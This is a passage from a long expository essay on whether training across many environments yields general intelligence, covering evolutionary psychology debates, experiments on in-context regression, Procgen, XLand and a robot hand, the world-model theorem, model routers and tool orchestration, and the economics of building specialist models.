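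Their tentative answer is to combine many specialised programs. People can see a man as a physical object, an animal, a son or a possible enemy, and they use different knowledge for each. A mind with ten such categories, each of which may or may not apply, can distinguish 1,024 combinations, most of which it will never have met. More general methods of reasoning can work within this structure because the specialised programs limit the number of possibilities. People also need to keep track of where a fact applies, since believing that "the mushrooms here are edible" can be fatal three miles away.

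This account predicts that people will improvise well with new combinations of familiar elements but get stuck when the elements themselves are new, and Cosmides and Tooby think this is what happens. If they are right, even human intelligence could not handle every environment.

### The evolutionary case for general mechanisms

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, give general mechanisms a much larger role. A specialised program connects a familiar kind of input to a response that worked in the past. A new kind of problem has no such connection, so something else has to solve it. The same reasoning applies to the rearranged warehouse.

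They accept that a purely general problem solver could not have evolved, because it couldn't tell which of countless possible problems to work on. They think that motives such as hunger solve this difficulty. Hunger sets a goal and signals when the animal has reached it, but doesn't determine the method. A hungry child can cry, copy a sibling or devise a plan to reach the biscuit tin.

Chiappe and MacDonald also question whether the conditions in which humans evolved were stable enough to favour only specialised programs. Pollen records from Europe show repeated, irregular changes between forest and cold steppe over the past million years, some within decades. The largest increases in the brain size of human ancestors coincided with the largest swings in climate. This is consistent with the idea that varied environments favour general ability, though many other things also changed over that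 period.

Other animals provide further evidence. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, which ravens don't encounter in the wild. Some birds pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. According to Heinrich, they did so without gradual trial and error. In other experiments, pigeons learned to push a box and, separately, to peck at a toy banana. They combined the two skills when a problem required both, but pigeons trained in only one skill failed.

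These results also fit Cosmides and Tooby's account, because each of the raven's movements may be innate, and only their combination was new. Both sides accept that minds have specialised parts and something that combines them. Chiappe and MacDonald argue that the combining part is general. They see no reason to call a mechanism specialised if it can judge the soundness of inferences on any subject.

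Brain research offers some support for this idea. Damage to a rat's frontal cortex impairs its ability to combine information from different experiences, but not its ability to learn its way around. In people, general intelligence predicts how well someone performs a new skill at first, but this influence disappears after enough practice if the task stays the same. A general mechanism seems to work out how to do the task, and practice then produces a more specialised one.

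### The 2017 debate about animals

Researchers often look for general intelligence by giving many individuals a range of tests. If the individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single statistical factor, called *g*, can account for much of the variation. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives the typical share as about 40 per cent, and reports that researchers have found such a factor in people, other primates, mice, dogs and some birds. For mice, *A Modular Mind?* gives a range of 23 to 44 per cent.

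Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this work and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, although they called for more tests of what *g* means. They describe the mind as a mixture of specialised skills that develop automatically with fixed content and others that an animal learns and practises until they become automatic. Because some skills are learned, as reading would be in humans, a mind can have many specialised skills without inheriting them all.

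*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the review in 2017 with replies from other researchers, several of them critical. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any animal's mind. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated a similar objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

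*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any individual is. Suppose that every mouse has a separate mental program for each test, with nothing in common between the programs, but that some mice are healthier than others. If health accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in each score, all the tests will be correlated and a single factor will explain 40 per cent of the variation, even though no mouse has a general mechanism. Now suppose that every mouse has the same excellent general mechanism. The mice will not differ in it, so it will produce no *g*.

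Other critics questioned the terms of the debate. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina found several meanings of general intelligence in the review. In *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, Hauser (2017) rejected the assumption that a mind must be either specialised or general, and denied that researchers regard specialised systems as necessarily inflexible.

The raven and pigeon experiments are better evidence for the argument about many environments than the *g* factor is, because they test whether an animal can solve an unfamiliar problem, but they don't show that varied environments caused the ability. Burkart and colleagues favour a cultural explanation, in which young animals build their skills with the help of others. A rival hypothesis, that general intelligence evolved as protection against unpredictable conditions, is much closer to the argument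 here.

Human evolution is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it proves that some environments can produce general intelligence, but not that many would. Only an intelligent species can ask how common such environments are, so any species that asks will find that its own ancestors lived in one, even if they are rare. Suppose every animal species could have as many neurons as humans do, without a heavier brain or one that used more energy, and then evolved for 100 million years with its body unchanged. If most species learned to do mathematics, general intelligence would be a common response to varied conditions. If hardly any did, then hands, language, a long childhood or something else about human ancestors must have been essential. Nobody can run this experiment, and people who have thought about it disagree about what would happen.

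### A collection of specialists with a selector

The main objection to the argument is that a single system can contain many narrow solvers and a selector that chooses between them. From the outside, this system would look like one solution for many environments. Cosmides and Tooby see the mind partly this way, and the effects of some brain injuries support their view. People with damage to a particular part of the brain can lose the ability to recognise faces but still recognise other objects, which would be surprising if one general process did both.

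A system can handle a known list of environments with a collection of specialised solvers instead of general intelligence. The collection may need more resources than a general procedure, but selection or training doesn't always find the solution that needs the fewest. Each new solver improves the score straight away, whereas a general procedure may be useless until most of it is in place. A developer who tests the system only on environments from the list can't tell whether it uses a collection of solvers or a general procedure.

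A collection of specialised solvers has difficulty with environments that aren't on its list. Its selector can often get by with the solver for the most similar known environment. For example, a robot's solution for one warehouse may work in another where only a single shelf has moved. But when the differences matter, none of the solvers is right, so improving the selector doesn't help. If new environments keep appearing, adding solvers only postpones the problem.

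A collection can handle more cases by running its solvers one after another. Ten solvers give 1,110 possible methods in sequences of up to three, and more than 11 billion in sequences of up to ten. That is too many to store a rule for when to use each one, so the selector has to work out which sequence suits the case, as the ravens did with the string. A selector that does this is a general procedure that uses specialists as parts.

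A system may also respond to an unfamiliar environment by building a new specialist for it. People usually learn a trade this way, and the findings about practice suggest that general intelligence matters most while the new skill is forming. Such a system learns in a general way but may use a different specialised skill in each environment. Improving its learning would help it master the next environment faster, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at those it already knows.

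So the reply about unseen environments rules out a fixed collection, but not one that can recombine its parts or add to them. In an environment new to both, a fixed collection should do about as well after an hour as in the first minute, because nothing in it changes, while a system that works out the environment or builds a specialist for it should improve with experience.

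## Experiments that vary the number of tasks or environments

Researchers have trained similar networks on increasing numbers of tasks to test whether enough variety makes a network switch from stored answers to a general procedure. They have used small mathematical problems, video games, a robot hand and language models. The mathematical problems give the clearest results because researchers know how an ideal specialist and an ideal generalist would behave on them.

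### Widening the range of tasks

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied it in small transformers that trained on nothing but regression problems, in which the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs:

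y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

A task is one set of ten weights. The transformer receives up to 50 sets of inputs with their outputs. To predict the output for new inputs, it has to infer the weights, or something equivalent, from these examples.

The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, and tasks are more alike when the angle between their directions is smaller. The researchers picked a central direction and trained each of 12 transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of it. The angle increased from 15° for the first transformer to 180° for the last, in steps of 15°, and 180° includes every direction. They then tested each transformer on tasks at all angles from the central direction, including almost opposite to it.

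Transformers with a training range below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the range and worse outside it. With a range of about 120° or more, they did about equally well in every direction, including directions missing from their training. When the researchers added random noise to the outputs, this change occurred at about 135°.

The specialised transformers had an advantage on familiar tasks. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers with a range of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares when given only a few examples. Ordinary least squares is the textbook method, which finds the weights that minimise the total squared error on the examples and uses no information about which tasks are likely.

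Suppose a courier charges one rate per kilogram and another per kilometre, and the only receipt shows £10 for carrying 1 kilogram over 1 kilometre. Rates of £8 and £2 fit the receipt, and so do £5 and £5. Someone who has only used firms that charge about £8 per kilogram will guess £8 and £2, which is probably right for another such firm and wrong elsewhere. A second receipt, for a delivery with a different ratio of weight to distance, is enough to work out both rates, so experience of local firms no longer helps. Similarly, least squares finds all ten weights exactly from ten noise-free examples. With many examples, the transformer with the 15° range did worse than least squares, even on the kind of task it was trained on.

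A mathematically ideal specialist would never infer a task outside its range, whatever examples it was given. The transformers with a range of 45° or more did better in the opposite direction than the ideal specialist could, although they were still far from a general solution.

The general solution appeared only when training covered most of the possible directions. In ten dimensions, a range of 90° covers half of all directions, which was not enough. A range of 120° covers about 94 per cent, and 135° covers more than 99 per cent. In three dimensions, the change also came near 120°, although that range covers only 75 per cent of directions. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of directions covered, but Goddard and colleagues have no theory that explains why the change comes near 120°.

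### The number of tasks

The experiment built on *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which varied the number of training tasks instead of their range. Each problem had eight weights and up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers compared each transformer with two ideal methods. One uses only the tasks in the training set and weighs them by how well they fit the examples. The other, ridge regression, allows any weights but penalises large ones, and is the best possible method for new tasks.

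With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method that considers only those tasks. It did very well on them and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. More examples of the same tasks made the transformer more of a specialist below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more of a generalist above it.

The training objective did not include performance on new tasks. The method that considers only the training tasks gets the best possible score on them, and the transformer scored slightly lower because it became more general. This supports the idea that training tends to produce a compact general procedure once the list of separate solutions gets long enough.

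Adding layers or making them wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. A transformer with half as many layers, each half as wide, had a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold. If size has the same effect in language models, which are vastly larger, their thresholds may be far higher. But thresholds also vary with the set-up, and Goddard and colleagues' transformers generalised with 2,048 tasks or fewer.

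Goddard and colleagues also varied the number and range of training tasks together, in 480 transformers. Transformers trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed at new tasks, even within the training range. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks within that range but not outside it. Transformers solved tasks in every direction only when the training tasks were both numerous and varied.

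Even training on a wide range of tasks has limits. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks.

### Games with generated levels

Earlier experiments with game-playing agents had provided similar evidence. An agent that always plays the same levels can memorise the moves, as the warehouse robot did with its lists. Procgen, an OpenAI benchmark, has 16 simple Atari-style video games, each with a program that generates almost unlimited levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained separate agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels of the same game.

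With small training sets, the agents did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones in almost every game. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels, so what an agent learned on one level helped it on others.

In another test, agents always played the levels in the same order and had to start again after each failure. They got good at the early levels and seemed to be learning the game. When the researchers randomised the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing they could use on other levels.

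In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels, and the smallest network hardly learned to play at all. In the regression experiments, however, a larger transformer needed more tasks before it generalised. Both results are possible because a larger network can memorise more answers but can also learn a complicated procedure more easily.

Procgen tested agents on new levels of the same games. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, also varied the goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each goal from simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player, because the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to stay out of sight. Combining such goals with different layouts and opponents or partners gives an enormous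 number of tasks.

After training on about 700,000 games, the XLand agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including capture the flag, which it had never played. This standard is easy to meet, since an agent earns reward for every moment in which its goal is met, even by luck. But the agent also behaved in ways that would help in many games, such as trying things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

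In XLand, training an agent on a fixed mixture of varied tasks failed, so the researchers kept changing the mixture to suit what the agent could already do. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved this agent's performance drastically, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

### Randomised simulations for a robot hand

A robot trained in simulation faces a distribution shift when it starts work, because no simulation matches the real machine exactly. OpenAI addressed this by training on a very large number of slightly different simulations, so that reality might look like one more variation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used this method to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. Each simulated attempt had its own friction, masses, block size, gravity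 and other properties.

They then counted how many turns in a row, up to 50, the real hand completed before it dropped the block or took too long. The table gives the median of ten attempts.

| Training simulations | Turns in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| Without noise in the measurements | 8.5 |
| Without variations in physics | 2 |
| Without delays, slack joints and random pushes | 2 |
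| No variations | 0 |

Reaching the same level of skill in simulation took about 3 years of simulated practice without variations and about 100 years with them. The variations didn't remove the gap between simulation and reality, since the hand's median in simulation was 50.

The researchers also compared networks with and without memory. The two did equally well in a single unchanging simulation. On the real hand, after training with all the variations, the network with memory achieved a median of 13 turns, and the networks without it achieved 3 or 3.5. After the network with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The network was apparently identifying which variation it was in and adjusting to it, as a general procedure would. However, the procedure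 was general only for turning blocks. With an eight-sided prism, the median was 5 even after further training, and with a ball, the hand never made more than a few turns in a row.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), increased the variety of simulations during training. Training started with one simulation, and the range of a property such as friction widened whenever the network did well at the edge of the current range. The researchers' hypothesis, which was close to the argument about many environments, was that a network with limited capacity would learn how to adapt once it could no longer memorise a solution for each simulation.

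The researchers tested the method on the block again. After almost 14 days of training, a network with ranges set by hand completed a median of 1 turn on the real hand, and one trained for about as long with automatically widened ranges completed 11.5. A larger and longer training run reached 42. These figures fit the hypothesis but don't show that limited capacity was the reason, because the researchers did not compare networks of different sizes.

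They also tried the 2018 network on the current hand. Although the network had trained on a wide range of simulations, its median fell from 13 turns to 2, probably because the laboratory had changed the hardware.

Training in simulation is still the standard way to teach robot hands to turn objects, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). Later systems can turn objects with shapes that were not in their training. A general language model can now also choose the variations in the simulation, and the survey reports that DrEureka, which uses this method, matched ranges chosen by people.

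### Language models in many environments

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning in collections of environments, many of which are programs that set problems and check the answers. A model may improve on new problems from its training environments, on environments it has never used, or on both. Only improvement on environments it has never used is evidence that the skill is general.

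A fair test of variety also has to keep the amount of training the same. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes a design in which every training run uses 7,680 samples, whatever the number of environments, and 30 of the 200 environments are left out of every run. A run that used all the other 170 would have about 45 samples from each, so the model would get more variety but less practice in each environment.

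Results on held-out environments mostly favour training on more environments. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on collections of reasoning environments of different sizes and tested them on 50 others. All four did better on these 50 as the training collection grew. Generating more problems from the same environments did not give the same improvement, even though a single environment can generate any number of problems.

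*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one model on 20,000 programming problems of a single kind and another on 20,000 spread over four kinds. The second model did better at mathematics, which was not part of the training.

On programming, the model with varied training did about as well as one trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and better when only one of ten attempts had to succeed. In this case, training on several kinds of problem improved performance on an unfamiliar subject without clearly reducing it on the familiar one. The two models' training problems also came from different sources, so the programming comparison can't show how much the variety contributed.

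*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments and tested them on unfamiliar tool tasks. More environments again helped, but the gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. *EnvFactory* interprets this as diminishing returns and suggests that the later environments may have overlapped with earlier ones. That may be right, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would likely be smaller even without diminishing returns.

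All these models were pretrained on a huge amount of text before they were trained in any environment. The extra training may have taught them new general skills or made them better at using skills they already had, and the gains on held-out environments are consistent with both explanations. The networks in the regression, Procgen and XLand experiments had no such pretraining.

### The world-model theorem

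Test scores don't show what a system has learned in order to perform well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach enough different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. "World model" has several meanings, from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In the theorem, it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

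The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. The robot has to press a red or a green button and then push the door ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

A competent robot presses green if k is 6, because green then succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, and red if k is 7, because red then succeeds about 62 per cent of the time. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 out of 10 can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. A robot that behaved as if the door opened half the time would switch at 5 and fail at that goal 85 per cent of the time. Repeating the test for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

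The theorem limits the error in each estimated probability:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. The *depth* n is the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often on every goal up to that depth. For the sticky door and the same δ, the error is at most 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

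The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can see the complete state and get from any state to any other. It doesn't apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly even though its choices contain no information about the probabilities.

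Real agents rarely meet the theorem's standard on every goal. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices. The model's error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, because it has to favour the likelier alternative when the difference is large. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

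The theorem supports part of the argument about many environments. Whatever its design, a system must know a great deal about its surroundings to be good at a wide range of long tasks. This applies even to a system that stores an answer for every goal. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so one could extract the same model from a table of answers large enough to meet the standard. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent plans, or that it has a general procedure instead of a list. Richens and colleagues say that it proves only that the information is there, not how the agent uses it.

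It also varies the goals within a single environment, but moving to a new environment takes more knowledge. Suppose the kettle in one kitchen always boils and whistles at the same time. A robot there only needs to know that the two happen together, whatever its goal. If someone removes the whistle, the robot has to know that boiling causes whistling, and not the reverse, or it may keep waiting for the whistle. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes of this kind must have learned causes as well as probabilities.

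Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks in which failure was fatal could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination evolved, even without a complicated social life or an uncertain food supply. This goes well beyond the proof, because knowing how one environment works would make those abilities possible, but an animal could have that knowledge and still not use it to plan or imagine.

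### How unrelated the environments were

The environments in each of these experiments had something in common. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticises the use of "environment scaling" to mean three different things, which are collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. Only the third comes close to what the argument about unrelated environments requires. The table shows what changed between training and testing and what stayed the same.

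| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The weights | A weighted sum of the same kind of inputs |
| Procgen | The levels | The game, its controls and its image format |
| XLand | The goals, layouts and other players | The physics, the controls and the kinds of condition |
| Robot hand | Friction, delays and other physical details | The hand and the job of turning a block |
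| *RLVE* | The type of reasoning problem | Problems with answers that a program can check |
| *EnvFactory* | The tools and what they do | The basic job of choosing and calling tools |

XLand is the most varied of the experiments that trained networks from scratch, but its 700,000 games had much in common. Walls and movement worked the same way in all of them, so the agent never had to relearn these in a new game. It also received its goal as an input, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. A procedure that handles every XLand game may therefore be useless in a card game.

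Environments for language models can differ from one another much more. The five in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) are an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a simulated household, a grid world and a crafting game based on Minecraft. Their rules and goals have little in common, but the model reads and writes text in all of them. Because text is so flexible, sharing a text interface may matter less than sharing a physics engine.

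New tasks can also come from a familiar environment. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains on 1,000 tasks from a simulated business environment and tests on 150 others from the same environment, as well as on outside benchmarks. A model could do well on the 150 tasks just by learning how that business works, so the outside benchmarks are the better test of a general skill.

The experiments needed environments that shared some structure, but the more structure two environments share, the narrower a procedure can be and still handle both. The best test would be to train a network from scratch on environments with different rules, goals and interfaces, then try it on others that differ just as much.

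## One general system, many specialists, or both

Developers can build a system that handles many tasks by training it on varied environments or by combining several systems. A selector can send each request to a specialist, a general model can call specialists as tools, or a general model can train or write a new specialist when a task requires one. These combinations can fail where one part hands work to another, even if each part does its own job well.

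### A selector in front of specialists

A selector, or *router*, reads a request and decides which model should answer it. It turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and from these it estimates how likely each model is to answer correctly. It may subtract something for the model's price. The model with the best result gets the request and answers alone. (Mixture-of-experts models do something similar for each token inside a single network.)

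Suppose a clinic uses one specialist system for questions about drugs, another for questions about bills, and a selector that sends each question to one of them. Each specialist is right 95 per cent of the time on its own subject and 40 per cent on the other's. If the selector picks the right specialist 90 per cent of the time, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 per cent. A generalist that is right 90 per cent of the time on both subjects would do slightly better overall, although each specialist beats it by five percentage points on its own subject.

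The hand-over can also go wrong. If a patient asks about a drug and then writes "how much does it cost?", the billing specialist needs the earlier message to identify what "it" refers to. Either specialist will give a poor answer to a question about parking, so the selector needs to detect that neither is suitable and have a general model to fall back on.

Researchers compare selectors with an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer when at least one model gives one. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 selection methods on five benchmarks. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of the oracle, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

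Lu and colleagues think that selectors mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which will get a particular question right. On their own benchmark of nine models, at most three models correctly answered 14 per cent of the questions, and these questions accounted for 65 per cent of the gap. Training on about 300,000 questions instead of 23,000, with larger networks and more fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMRouterBench* that several recent methods, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than sending every question to the best single model.

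Part of the gap may be luck that no selector could predict. If five models each toss a coin to answer a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is right 97 per cent of the time, so that is the oracle's score, while any real selector scores 50 per cent. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes this point in its title.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. They reproduced 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113 without assuming that the versions had specialised. Light further training on different datasets produced little specialisation and no benefit from a selector. Stronger training did produce specialists, but a selector helped only when the researchers set a strict standard for counting a problem as reliably solved.

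Luck probably matters less when the models have less in common. When Lu and colleagues had each model answer every question on one benchmark ten times and counted the majority result, about 93 per cent of the gap remained.

Most of the models in these studies are general, with overlapping strengths. Telling a chess position from a protein sequence is much easier than choosing between such models, and the easy distinctions may provide most of the benefit of routing. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model got right in both of two runs. Choosing one model in advance for each type of task recovered 21 of the 29.

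Lee finally chose a fixed table that assigns a model to each combination of task type and language. It got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. However, Lee chose the models and tested them on the same questions, with only 14 for each combination, so some choices may have been lucky. Repeating the whole test unchanged altered 5.37 per cent of the individual scores.

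OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it was buggy at launch, and OpenAI soon said it had fixed the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the company later removed the router for free users and for subscribers paying $5 a month. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default.

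### A general model that calls specialists

A general model can keep control of the conversation and use specialists as tools. Suppose a student asks a chess tutor why a move was bad. The general model reads the question and a description of each available tool, then selects a chess engine. It writes the position in the format the engine accepts. The harness runs the engine and returns the best move and an evaluation, which the general model explains to the student. If the student also wants a training plan, the model can write one itself or call another tool.

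This arrangement handles requests that need several specialists, or that no specialist covers, better than a selector does, because the general model can do part of the work. But it involves more hand-overs that can go wrong. The tutor may answer from memory when it should call the engine. It may also copy the position incorrectly, in which case the engine will accurately analyse the wrong position. Stockfish doesn't necessarily reject bad input, as the illegal position with a pawn on the first rank showed. The tutor may also misread the engine's reply.

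These errors compound. Suppose the tutor calls the engine in 97 per cent of the cases where it should and copies the position correctly 95 per cent of the time, the engine is right 99 per cent of the time, and the tutor explains the result correctly 96 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the student gets a correct explanation only about 88 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96). A better engine would hardly help. Having the tutor show the student the position before analysing it would help more.

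The coordinating model can be small. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to manage tools and other models. The model scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, compared with 35.1 per cent for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. The models it called contributed to this score, and GPT-5 is now an old model. Still, the result suggests that deciding which model or tool should do a job takes less capacity than doing it. The coordinator also worked with tools that were not in its training, which a selector with a fixed list of models can't do.

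### A specialist made when needed

If no specialist exists for a task, a general model could make one. For example, a courier firm might use its general model to read thousands of delivery notes every day. The model would identify the recurring task and define its input as a photograph of a note and its output as an address. It would then collect examples, have people check some of them, and train a small model on the rest. After testing the small model on notes kept out of training, the general model would send future notes to it. For a simpler job, such as adding up the day's charges, the general model could write an ordinary program instead of training a model.

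In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described this arrangement several years before general models could attempt it. He describes all possible tasks as a space and each AI service as a tile that covers part of it. A selector finds the tile nearest to a request. If the request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower system makes a new service to fill the gap, so the first use requires extra data and computing. An even broader and more resource-intensive system that does AI research could back up this one.

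If a general model can build specialists when they are needed, a request that no existing specialist covers leads to a delay instead of a failure. But the general model may define the task wrongly and produce a specialist that is very good at the wrong task. If the general model labels the training examples, the specialist will learn any labelling mistakes, and if the general model also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistakes. A specialist for reading addresses could pass every test and still confuse 1 and 7, because the general model confused them in both the training examples and the tests.

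Some of these steps already happen. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the explanations that the chess model C1-4B learned from, and a general model can choose the variations for a robot hand's simulated training. In both cases, though, researchers set the task and judged the result. No one seems to have published measurements of a general model that does the whole job whenever a request calls for it.

### When a specialist pays for itself

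Suppose that a specialist costs F to build and s per use, and that a general model costs g per use. If the two do the job equally well, the specialist pays for itself after

F / (g − s) uses.

If a specialist costs $50,000 to build and $0.004 per use, and the general model costs $0.05 per use, the specialist breaks even after 50,000 / 0.046, or about 1.09 million uses. The break-even point can be much lower for longer tasks. At the prices Noeri reports for legal work, $6.40 a task for the general model and $0.92 for the specialist, a $50,000 specialist would break even after about 9,100 tasks.

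A specialist also needs upkeep, because someone has to host it, test it and retrain it when conditions change. If upkeep costs M a month and there are v uses a month, the time to recover the cost is

F / (v(g − s) − M) months.

The table uses the $50,000 example.

| Uses per month | Months to recover cost, no upkeep | Months to recover cost, upkeep of $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54 | never |
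| 100,000 | 10.9 | 19.2 |
| 200,000 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A newer general model can make a specialist take longer to pay for itself. Suppose the firm with 200,000 uses a month has had its specialist for four months and recovered $28,800 when a new general model offers to do the job for $0.02 per use. The specialist now saves only $1,200 a month after upkeep, so recovering the remaining $21,200 takes almost 18 more months. The firm should still keep the specialist, because the $50,000 is already spent and the specialist still saves money each month. But if the firm had expected the price cut, it might not have built the specialist. If the general model's price fell below $0.014 per use, the saving would no longer cover the upkeep.

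Mistakes can matter more than the price of each use. Bridgewater's specialist made 6.5 fewer mistakes per 100 decisions than the best general model. If each mistake costs a dollar, a similar advantage in the example would save another $0.065 per use and lower the break-even point to about 450,000 uses. If the specialist in the example instead made five more mistakes per 100 than the general model, it would never pay for itself.

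Many firms have a few very common tasks and many rare ones. Suppose a firm has three tasks that each come up 250,000 times a month and 500 others that each come up 500 times. A specialist for one of the common tasks recovers its cost in a little over five months. A specialist for a rare task would save $23 a month, which is less than its upkeep. The firm should build specialists for the three common tasks and use a general model for the rest.

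Those who expect general systems to cost less argue that this calculation leaves out the expense of finding the right specialist for each job, learning how to use it and coordinating it with the others. A general model takes instructions in ordinary language and can attempt a task that nobody planned for. It can also use data from other subjects when a task has little of its own. Shakespeare wrote only 154 sonnets, for example, which are too few to train a model on alone.

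A specialist language model can cost as little as $50,000, partly because someone else has already paid to train the general model it starts from. Building a specialist this way saves money per use but depends on continued investment in general models.

### Armstrong's three abilities

These calculations assume that the costs are known. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, gives an example in which everything depends on them. It scores an AI from 0 to 100 on each of three abilities, social, spatial and scientific. An AI's power is the product of its scores, because a more balanced rival could exploit any great weakness. The product seems to favour generalists. But Armstrong asks what would happen if the following systems took equal effort to build:

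- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

The most specialised system is then the most powerful. The table compares each system with a balanced one that takes the same effort, where effort is now the sum of the three scores.

| System | Power | Effort | Power of a balanced system with the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
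| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 45 | 3,375 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 110 | about 49,300 |

Under this assumption, the balanced system is almost 20 times as powerful as the (100, 5, 5) specialist.

Doubling any one of the three abilities doubles the power, so the best balance depends on how much effort each doubling takes. Suppose the effort needed to improve one ability doesn't depend on the others. If each doubling takes more effort than the last, it is best to improve the weakest ability, and a balanced system is more powerful. If every doubling takes the same effort, balance makes no difference. Specialising is better only if doublings take less effort as an ability grows. Armstrong's numbers imply that they do, because reducing one ability from 10 to 5 frees enough effort to raise both of the others from 10 to 20.

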